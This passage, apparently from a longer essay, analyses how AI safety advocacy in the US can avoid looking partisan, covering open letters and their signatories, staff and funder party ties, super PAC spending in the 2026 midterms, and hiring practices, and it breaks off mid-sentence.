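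The 2025 superintelligence statement was short but made a demanding request, a ban on the technology until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. It gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort.

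The last column of the table shows how many of the people that organisers or reporters singled out have clear ties to one side of American politics.

| Letter | Organiser | Request | Prominent signers with party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop the largest training runs for six months | Almost none; Andrew Yang had run for the Democratic nomination but since left the party |
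| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | One Democrat: Representative Ted Lieu |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | Three on the right: Bannon, Beck, Johnnie Moore. Two Democratic officials: Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Company employees, with two non-profits | Develop tools for pacing AI research | One former official from each side: Dean Ball (Trump), Ben Buchanan (Biden) |

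The superintelligence statement has the widest political range of signatories. Moore, an evangelical leader, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Rice was President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Gizmodo noted that former members of Congress from each party signed.

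These names may have helped the statement get a fair hearing from conservatives. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported it neutrally and listed Bannon and Beck along with Rice. But the names did not win over the White House. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before, and the administration did not change its policy. No sitting Republican member of Congress is among the prominent names on the four letters, so the letters are poor evidence that Republicans in Congress would vote for AI safety bills.

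The employees' letter attracted its signers through careful wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, explains three of the drafters' choices: asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the worst dangers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, suggests that the slightly vague language may have been a response to the political climate, since the Trump administration was restricting some frontier models at the time. The letter criticises neither party, which probably made it easier for both Ball and Buchanan to sign.

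The letter's wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A colleague who also signed was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that phrases like "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought the drafters were right to make it ambiguous.

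Organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, made a similar choice. They built their message around losing meaningful human control because most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted would not have signed a text centred on extinction. If a letter's purpose is to show that concern is widespread, it is reasonable to accept vague wording in order to get a broad list of signers. A vague letter is less useful for getting a law passed, because a legislator who asks the signers what they want will get incompatible answers.

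The letter was carefully worded, but critics were still suspicious of its signers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed the main complaints: that China would not wait, that the companies could stop on their own, and that big firms wanted rules to keep out competitors. Warnings from AI executives also failed to convince conservatives in the Engagious dial tests, so a long list of company names may do little to persuade Republicans.

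### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, and nearly 300 people attended. Bernie Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and promoted his planned ban on superintelligence. Steve Bannon spoke directly after him. "We're not doomers," Bannon said, but he did not want to give the technology companies "carte blanche".

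Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed on the problem much more than on the remedy, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders hoped Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send home every Chinese national in an American laboratory. A reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* had suggested that AI safety might split nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right, and the two speeches fit that prediction well.

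Speaking at an event carries a risk that signing a fixed text does not, because speakers don't know beforehand what the others will say. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" a day after Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax. A Republican legislator speaking at the same event would have had to answer for that remark.

The institute had already issued a shared text in March, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, with 33 principles on human control, liberty and corporate accountability. Its endorsers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. An organisation has many chances to disagree with a list that long. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but published a note alongside its endorsement saying that some provisions on liability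 and competition needed more work. Other groups can ask to do the same.

Hindustan Times noted that a partisan divide remained despite the mixed line-up. The Democratic leaders in both chambers had called for urgent action, while the Republican speaker thought the companies should regulate themselves. Bannon has an audience but no vote in Congress, and many business-minded Republicans dislike him.

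A less famous group of signatories may have been more useful. The day after the assembly, ten House members sent congressional leaders a letter that cited the attack on Hugging Face and asked them to advance AI legislation urgently. Seven were Democrats and three were Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick), according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Coverage could make even this letter seem partisan. Common Dreams, a progressive site, presented it as a contrast with Trump and the speaker, and Obernolte would not have wanted to introduce it to a Republican colleague that way.

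### What taking sides does to trust

The best evidence on the harm of taking sides comes from the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to read about the endorsement. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. They were also substantially less likely to ask for a *Nature* article on how well vaccines worked when Zhang offered one.

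Biden supporters became slightly more trusting, though most of the increases could be due to chance. The endorsement hardly changed what people thought of either candidate, so the journal lost readers' trust without noticeably helping Biden. Trump supporters also lost some trust in scientists in general. If the same thing happens in AI safety, one group's partisan statement could reduce trust in other groups that had nothing to do with it.

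A scientific journal's endorsement of a candidate may be a poor guide to how people react when a campaign group signs a letter about AI testing. The endorsement is much more partisan, and people may expect more neutrality from a journal. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues found that scientists can argue for a policy without losing much credibility. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist. Readers found him about equally credible whether he gave information or called for carbon dioxide limits at power plants. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear plants.

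In a later study, *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate the credibility of invented academics who had expressed different personal political views online. Participants rated politically neutral academics as the most credible. Stronger political posts reduced credibility more, particularly among readers with opposing political views.

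No published experiment seems to have tested how signing an AI letter affects trust in the signer among each party's supporters. Studies of scientists suggest that letters praising or attacking a politician are the riskiest, and that a letter asking for a specific AI law is much safer.

### The case against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* applies this worry to everything safety advocates say in public. It describes an astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She warns the public on television and testifies to Congress, but she also posts constantly about zoning. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid.

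*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* proposes that AI safety groups take only the political positions their mission requires, which it calls "load-bearing". It does not ask them to stay out of politics altogether, since restricting computing power and negotiating treaties are political acts. It classes opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East as "hobby politics". Organisations would endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety. Employees would keep other causes to themselves, more strictly the more public their job was.

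One reader tested the argument against two campaigners. The reader thought Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other causes. Richard Stallman, who campaigns for free software, posts about Palestine, child development and petty disputes over terminology, yet nobody could doubt that he considers climate change an emergency. The author replied that every unrelated post still pushes away people who disagree with it. Stallman's example is a fair response to the claim that talking about other things makes a person look insincere, but it doesn't address the point about losing allies, which the experiment on academics' political posts supports.

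Other critics think the causes cannot be separated. Many people in AI safety trace several problems to one source, such as society's failure to coordinate. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by first making a few people dictators will see defending courts and elections as part of AI safety. The essay's rule can't settle that disagreement, because which political causes are essential to AI safety depends on what the signer expects to go wrong.

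Silence can also look like complicity. If a government threatens an organisation's immigrant employees, for example, and the organisation says nothing, their colleagues may take that as consent, and some may leave. The Pentagon dispute in February was a harder case because it involved both autonomous weapons, which clearly bear on human control of AI, and domestic surveillance, which is mainly a question of civil liberties. A safety group that joined the Google and OpenAI employees would have taken their position on both issues and opposed the Trump administration's Pentagon. It could instead have published its own statement about the weapons.

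A rule against signing statements on causes other than AI safety works best as a default with a written exception. The exception could let a group speak on another subject when the outcome would directly change its ability to reduce AI risk, or when its own staff are in danger, provided the statement explains the connection. It needs to be narrow because someone who cares enough about a cause can almost always link it to AI.

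### What employees say in their own names

People often sign "in a personal capacity", meaning they are not speaking for their employer. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* applies that label to all of its signers' comments. The label helps careful readers, but reporters still identify people by job title. Few readers would take the signature of Anthropic's chief executive as a private citizen's opinion, and the company also endorsed the letter.

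A "personal capacity" label is more believable for a junior engineer than for a policy director who meets legislators every week. An organisation could ask its executives, spokespeople and lobbyists not to post about parties or unrelated disputes, while leaving other staff free to do so without mentioning their employer. It should explain this policy to candidates before hiring them and apply it equally to left-wing and right-wing causes. A total ban would be unfair to staff and possibly illegal, since states including California and New York protect some political activity outside work.

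People can also sign anonymously. In akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers gave an employer but no name. Anonymous signatures show how many employees agree without exposing them, but they cannot reassure a Republican reader that any particular conservative has signed.

### How to decide

An organisation can work through five checks before signing.

1. List every request and accusation in the text. Sign only if the organisation would defend each one to a legislator from either party, and would sign the same words if the officials they criticise belonged to the other party.
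2. Find out who the organiser is, who pays for the campaign and who will write the press release. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of the superintelligence statement quotes one signer saying it is "not a ban" in the usual sense and the institute's president saying that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Ask how the organiser verifies names too. The pause letter briefly listed Xi Jinping, who had not signed it.
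3. Ask for the confirmed signers and count those with party ties. If nearly all of them come from one side, offer to sign once an agreed number from the other side have joined.
4. Check the date. A letter that criticises politicians shortly before an election will look like campaigning. American charities with 501(c)(3) status can also lose their tax exemption if they support or oppose a candidate, so they need legal advice. Waiting until after the vote is a sensible default for any letter that names an officeholder, unless Congress is about to decide on the subject.
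5. Decide whether the organisation or an individual should sign, and whether the employer's name will appear.

An organisation should not sign a statement it doesn't believe, because that would be dishonest even if the signatories were politically balanced. A lopsided list of signatories is a weaker reason to refuse, because somebody has to sign first, and a group that conservatives trust may make other conservatives comfortable signing.

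### An invented letter

Suppose a president has ended a federal requirement to test frontier AI. A campaign run by former staff of the opposing party plans to publish this letter three weeks before a congressional election:

> The president has sneered at scientists, sold out working families to his billionaire friends and left Americans defenceless against AI. Congress must stand up to him. We call for independent testing of the most powerful AI systems before release, and an end to this administration's attacks on our democracy.

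Forty AI researchers have signed, along with 11 former officials from the opposing party and one retired legislator from the president's party.

An AI safety group would want the testing, but it has no special knowledge of whether the president sold out working families. A group that sees concentrated power as the main danger from AI might defend the clause about democracy, but the letter doesn't identify any particular attack, so signers would be endorsing whatever accusation each reader had in mind. The organiser's background, the 11-to-1 list and the date would probably lead reporters to treat the letter as an election attack that some scientists had signed.

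The group should decline this version and offer to sign another:

> We call on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful AI systems before release. The president ended the federal testing requirement this year. We think that was a mistake, and we ask him to restore the requirement.

The new version still criticises the president, but for a decision about AI testing, and the group could make the same criticism of a president from either party. The group could ask the organiser to publish after the election and use the extra weeks to recruit more signers from the president's party. If Congress were voting on a testing bill that month, waiting would make the letter too late to influence the vote, and the group could publish the new version on its own instead.

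A staff researcher who agrees with the original letter could sign it without naming the group. The policy director should not sign, because legislators from the president's party would probably bring it up at their next meeting. Some employees may feel that refusing to sign the original is too easy on the president. The group can show them its own public criticism of his decision, though a fiercer letter would have received more attention just before an election.

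## Balancing party ties among staff, advisers and funders

A legislator's aide who receives a letter about AI testing can find out within minutes where its authors used to work and which candidates they gave money to. Career histories are online, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a federal candidate more than $200. The aide can't judge as quickly whether people could lose control of a future AI system, so it is reasonable to look at who is making the claim and who pays them.

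Opponents of AI regulation can get Republicans to dismiss a warning, even a correct one, by persuading them that it comes from Democrats. Critics of the industry use the same tactic on Democrats. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, urged several House Democrats to disavow an endorsement from the super PAC Leading the Future, whose funders it described as Trump's biggest backers in tech.

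### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known charge of this kind in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1bn turning Americans against AI. Sacks blamed billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of the main dangers to humanity. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud.

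The $1bn figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She traced more than that to a small circle of donors and found that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest. Her total covers efforts to study existential risk as well as reduce it, so it includes research and not just publicity. The hundreds of groups on her map use similar language, but that doesn't show that anyone coordinates them.

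Sacks had weaker evidence that the money changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same survey put the American figure at about 35% in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so Americans became slightly more positive about AI while the campaign was supposedly turning them against it.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks wrote on X at the start of March 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, and the post drew nearly 60 million views. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, did join the company. The Information's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* also mentions that Anthropic hired Biden-era Democrats.

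Bruce Reed, who oversaw AI policy in Biden's White House, joined Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Anthropic has also recruited a Republican. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined its board in February 2026. Dean Ball went from the current Trump administration to OpenAI, so AI companies have recruited from administrations of both parties.

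The company that has done most to support regulation employs former Biden officials, and much of the field's funding comes from a Democratic donor. Sacks was wrong to treat all this as one plot, but an advocacy group that simply calls his charge absurd will lose credibility with Republicans and anyone else who checks it.

### What surveys and donation records show

No published survey covers the staff of AI safety advocacy groups. The closest evidence is the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey of 2,078 people worldwide. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while another 7% called themselves libertarian. In a separate count of the movement's American members, 77% leaned left and 2% leaned right.

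These figures may not describe AI safety staff well. Many respondents work on poverty or animal welfare, many people in AI safety are not effective altruists, and the organisers do not know how well the people who chose to respond represent the movement. The survey also gives weak evidence that conservatives are more likely to leave the movement. The organisers could not trace about 85% of the right-leaning respondents from 2022 in the 2024 data, compared with about 75% of those on the left. But only 79 right-leaning people responded in 2022, and some of them may have skipped the 2024 survey without leaving the movement.

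Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found in donation records that Anthropic employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The two largest recipients were Democrats who had written state AI safety laws, Alex Bores of the New York Assembly ($186,000) and Scott Wiener (more than $110,000). The donors gave an average of $12,500 each, so they numbered only about 70 in a company with thousands of employees. They may also have cared more about the candidates' laws than about their party, and no Republican in Congress or running for it had written a comparable law.

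Employees do not necessarily share their bosses' politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50m to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Mission Local. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, counts $611m in political gifts from the donors behind AI safety, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Moskovitz, the field's most important funder, gave only 22% of that total, but his $135m all went to Democrats, so the critics have a point about him. The list also includes Reid Hoffman, an AI investor who is publicly optimistic about the technology, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who was a large Democratic donor long before he joined Anthropic's board.

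Two other major AI safety donors, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, are Estonian and Canadian, and American law bars most foreigners from giving to candidates. Bankman-Fried said in 2022 that he had secretly given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats. His FTX colleague Ryan Salame later pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions, mainly to Republicans. The Bull Moose Project also says in a press release that effective altruist groups have spent $6bn supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. That total appears to include $3.9bn in grants from Moskovitz's foundation, many of them for things like malaria prevention.

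The evidence is consistent on the direction of the lean, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. An advocacy group can learn more from its own staff list than from any of these numbers.

### One mixed organisation or several separate ones

A group that leans heavily to one side can hire people with experience on the other. It can also stay much as it is and support separate groups that each speak to their own side.

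Having staff from both parties helps most when a group is writing a single bill. Someone who has worked for Republicans can point out that a phrase sounds like a Biden programme before the letter goes out. The group makes the same request of every office, so legislators who compare notes have no reason to be suspicious. But a lone Republican in a group with Democratic donors may look like a token hire, and conservatives may decide that this person has changed sides.

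Separate groups can argue from their own principles. Alliance for a Better Future can make a religious case about children and work without asking a progressive colleague to defend it. The American Conservative attributes the influence of another right-leaning group, the Foundation for American Innovation, partly to its ability to talk to AI sceptics, techno-optimists and people who are undecided. The foundation is broadly optimistic about AI and has received funding from Open Philanthropy, which counts against the theory that Moskovitz's money funds only groups that warn of AI catastrophe.

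But a separate group helps only if it is independent. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner ran an article headlined "From effective altruists to MAGA" about the "odd origins" of Humans First, an AI campaign aimed at the right. Reporters will usually find a shared funder or founder, and the connection looks worse if the group hid it than if it disclosed it on its website. A funder can test for independence by asking whether the conservative group could publicly oppose the funder's favourite bill and still get its grant renewed.

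Public First combines the two models. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a project that tracks political money, describes a parent non-profit, Public First Action, with a super PAC for each party. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads one, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads the other. Leading the Future has the same design, with one Republican and one Democratic strategist in charge, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). This gives each party a familiar person to deal with, but the two arms aren't independent, because they share a parent and many donors.

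### How conservatives took up criminal justice reform

Prison reform is the best precedent for separate groups. In the early 1990s Republicans campaigned on long sentences, and most organisations that wanted fewer people in prison were on the left. *Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, explains how a few conservatives changed their own side's position.

Chuck Colson, an aide to President Nixon, and Pat Nolan, a Republican leader in California's legislature, had served time in prison. They made a Christian case for giving prisoners a second chance. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated prisons as an expensive government programme with poor results. In 2007 Texas put $241m into treatment and alternatives to prison instead of building the extra prisons that officials expected to need. Three years later the foundation launched a campaign called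 Right on Crime, whose supporters included Newt Gingrich and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general. In December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences, after the Senate passed it 87 to 12.

Dagan and Teles argue that conservatives listened because the messengers had strong conservative credentials and made their case from conservative principles, without asking Republicans to accept a liberal diagnosis of the justice system. Barber and Pope similarly found that Trump could win Republicans over to liberal policies.

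The reformers also had advantages that AI safety advocates lack. Crime had been falling for more than a decade, and closing a prison saves money that fiscal conservatives can measure. Frontier AI rules offer no such saving. Prison reform also took a long time. The First Step Act came 11 years after the Texas budget, and Colson had founded his prison ministry in 1976. AI safety advocates would do better to work with conservative groups that already worry about AI, even if those groups put children or jobs first, than to try to build a new conservative movement.

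### Which posts matter most

Political contacts belong largely to individuals. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists were as skilled as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Advocacy differs from commercial lobbying, but a Republican office is still more likely to return a call from a former colleague than from a stranger with the same briefing paper.

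That suggests that an advocacy group should think about party ties post by post instead of trying to balance its whole staff.

| Post | Importance of party ties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | High | They ask for meetings and negotiate wording |
| Chief executive and spokespeople | High | Audiences identify the group with them |
| Board and senior advisers | High | They approve positions, and their names are on the website |
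| Policy researchers | Medium | Someone should know what each party will object to |
| Technical researchers | Low | Legislators care whether their findings are right |
| Finance and operations | Low | They rarely represent the group in public |

The ratings are judgements, because researchers have not compared AI advocacy groups with different kinds of staff. Sacks's attack on Anthropic suggests that even a junior employee can become politically important if they recently held a visible government job.

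Appointing an adviser does little to protect an organization from seeming partisan unless the adviser has some influence over it. A board member who sees contentious statements before they go out can stop a press release that calls Republicans corrupt, but a retired Republican senator who attends two meetings a year cannot.

### Hiring for balance without a party test

A group in Washington cannot simply advertise for a Republican, because the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act bars employers of any size from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or treating them worse because of their political affiliation. The law sometimes lets political organisations prefer people who share their politics, but a group that calls itself non-partisan could hardly rely on that exception. Federal job discrimination law does not generally protect party affiliation in private employment, and state laws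 vary, so groups with offices in several places need legal advice.

Employers may ask for relevant experience, provided the requirement doesn't effectively select by party. Requiring "five years in a Republican office", for example, would exclude almost every Democrat. It is safer to ask for "a record of winning Republican support for legislation", which describes what the group needs and allows a Democrat who has done it to apply. Interviewers should not ask how candidates vote, and managers should not ask existing staff to declare a party just to record the balance.

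Most of what a group can lawfully do to balance party ties among its staff happens before anyone applies. A group that advertises only through effective altruist networks will mostly hear from people on the left. It could send the same advertisement to conservative think tanks, Republican committee staff, Christian colleges with public policy programmes and veterans' organisations. It could also remove requirements that needlessly put conservatives off, such as a cover letter about the applicant's commitment to progressive values.

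Employers can make sure that staff know the career risks of political donations without telling them what to do with their own money. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, advises people who might work in a Republican administration to think carefully before giving to Democrats. A comment under *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* repeats a claim by people in government that the Trump administration illegally checks job candidates' records of support for Democrats. The claim is hearsay, but donation records are easy to search. As with signing letters in a personal capacity, the case for restraint is strongest for staff who meet legislators.

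### What the law allows groups to spend

Election spending creates the most visible party ties of all, and American law treats different kinds of organisation very differently.

| Who is spending | Support for candidates | Public list of donors |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Allowed if it is not the main activity | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Unlimited, without coordination | Yes |
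| Individual giving to a campaign | $3,500 per candidate per election | Yes, above $200 |

Charities can still lobby for bills. A charity that opts into the standard spending test and spends $2m a year on its mission may use up to $250,000 of that for lobbying. It cannot praise a candidate's AI record to help them win, even if it does the same for a candidate from the other party.

A super PAC must name its donors, but one of those donors can be a 501(c)(4) group that keeps its own donors secret. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows that Public First's Democratic arm had raised $20.7m by the end of September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, Public First Action had raised $80m by the end of June and does not disclose its donors. Anthropic disclosed its own $20m gift to the group and barred its use in elections.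 Critics can reasonably point out that voters cannot check who gave the rest.

### How the AI super PACs divided their money

Most of the two networks' spending on federal candidates is public. The table's figures for Public First combine its Democratic and Republican arms and run to 1 December. Those for the Republican arm come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The figures for the other network come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and run to 22 November.

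| Network | For Democrats ($m) | For Republicans ($m) | Against Democrats ($m) | Against Republicans ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 17.9 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Public First, without the Bores race | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Leading the Future | 10.3 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Leading the Future, without the Bores race | 10.3 | 18.8 | 0 | 0 |

Public First looks like a Democratic network because of a single race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where it spent $15m on Bores. In all other races, it spent about two and a half times as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats. More than half of the money it spent against Republicans went into primaries, where it helped another Republican. Leading the Future favoured Republicans by almost two to one among the candidates it supported.

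Equal grants to each party's arm can hide unequal spending. Leading the Future gave $10m each to its Democratic and Republican arms in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its Democratic arm had spent $18.8m by December, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), but it used $8.2m of that to attack Bores, a Democrat.

The table leaves out a lot of money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's own total at more than $63m and Leading the Future's at $54m or more. The spending missing from the table probably includes issue advertising and state campaigns. Without a breakdown by party, nobody outside the networks can tell whether their total spending was more balanced than the table shows.

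### What the money achieved

Bores lost in June despite the $15m. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a defeat for the network's candidate more than for its cause. The fight also weakened Leading the Future, on the other side. Brockman backed out of giving it a further $25m after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reports. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Conway had given only $500,000, but his departure left Leading the Future's Democratic arm without a prominent Democratic donor.

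After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races. Of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed, 10 won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future did better mostly because it favored safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect.

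Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Leading the Future and its data-centre affiliate spent $4.8m on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

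In Florida's 25th District, Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, the reverse of what Sacks's account would suggest. Moskowitz won by about five points, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First did better in Nebraska, where the Republican senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat with modest help from the network.

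Campaign spending also may not secure a politician's support on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2m on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. A politician who accepts help from an AI safety super PAC could likewise oppose the policies it favours.

### Leicht's warning about narrow funding

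More money is coming to AI safety advocacy, because employees of the leading AI companies expect to become very rich when those companies go public. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that this money could damage the cause if it flows through a few visible organisations. Opponents would have one target to raise money against, and candidates might avoid AI altogether, as he thinks some already have, for fear of attracting millions of dollars in attack ads.

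Leicht also fears that narrow funding limits the range of tactics. After Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he describes as connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. He complains that legislators willing to trade some state laws for federal safety rules could find no well-funded safety group to support them, though he does not say that Americans for Responsible Innovation was wrong to prefer state laws. He would like many separate groups, including one that could work with a heterodox Republican and another that could work with a populist Democrat who distrusts the AI companies.

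Donors already fund both parties. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, gave $100,000 to each of Public First's two arms, and Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000 to each. Outside the Bores race, the network did more for Republicans than for Democrats. This is good evidence against the claim that AI safety money only helps Democrats. It doesn't answer Leicht's main point, because two arms of one network can still share a strategy and make the same mistake. Funding both parties can also add to the suspicion that donors are buying access rather than supporting a cause.

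Leicht himself sets out a stronger reply from supporters of a single large network. A divided movement may be too weak to beat the industry, and Democrats, who are likely to write most technology rules, need allies in the unions and child safety groups that dislike such trades. Leicht answers that extra money in a bitter contest achieves little once voters care about the issue. The Bores race fits that view, though one primary is not much evidence. His own plan would have drawbacks too, because experienced political staff are scarce and a dozen safety groups with different demands could give a hesitant legislator an excuse to do nothing.

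An ordinary advocacy group can act on the useful part of the warning without settling the argument. It can limit how much of its budget comes from one donor, publish the names of its large donors and refuse gifts that give donors a say over its positions. If it wants to influence elections, it should do so through a legally separate organisation with its own staff and board. Many people will still treat the two as one group, so the advocacy group should expect to answer for its partner's spending.

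### Three hires for a group of twelve

Suppose an AI safety charity in Washington employs twelve people. Ten are Democrats, one used to work for a Republican senator, and one has no party ties. The charity can afford to hire three more, and its director wants Republican offices to stop treating it as a Democratic group.

Even if all three newcomers were Republicans, Democrats would still make up 10 of the 15 staff. The charity therefore can't balance its staff with these hires, and choosing people by party would break the law anyway. If its normal recruiting drew applicants who resembled the respondents to the effective altruism survey, 4.5% of whom were on the right, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one of the three hires leaned right. If wider advertising meant that a third of the equally qualified finalists were on the right, the chance would be about 70%.

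The director decides to fill these posts:

| Post | Requirement | Where to advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Head of legislative work | Has won Republican support for a bill or amendment | Both parties' committee staff, trade associations, conservative think tanks |
| Spokesperson | Has regularly placed stories in conservative and mainstream media | Newsrooms, campaigns, religious and veterans' groups |
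| AI testing researcher | Can design and run tests of dangerous capabilities | Universities, AI companies, national laboratories |

The researcher's advertisement leaves out political experience because the job doesn't need it. The timing helps fill the other two jobs, because many people who know how Republican offices work will be job hunting around January 2027. Republicans lose control of congressional committees that month, along with much of the money for committee staff, and aides to defeated members will need new jobs too.

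The director should give the head of legislative work the right to see every public statement that names a politician before it is published. Otherwise, the new hire would spend meetings apologising for colleagues' statements. The charity should also look for two board members with experience in Republican politics, so that the new staff are not its only conservative contacts.

If the best candidates for all three jobs are Democrats, the charity should hire them. It would still have a lobbyist who knows how to win Republican votes and a spokesperson whom conservative editors trust, and those strengths matter more to its work than how either of them votes.

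## Responding when a party leader attacks or adopts the cause

Advocates cannot control what a president says about their cause. In September 2026 President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and, two weeks later, signed a safety agreement with six AI companies. The agreement adopted some of the advocates' proposals.

### From a resignation to an accord

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and the post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men said current models could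 not do this.

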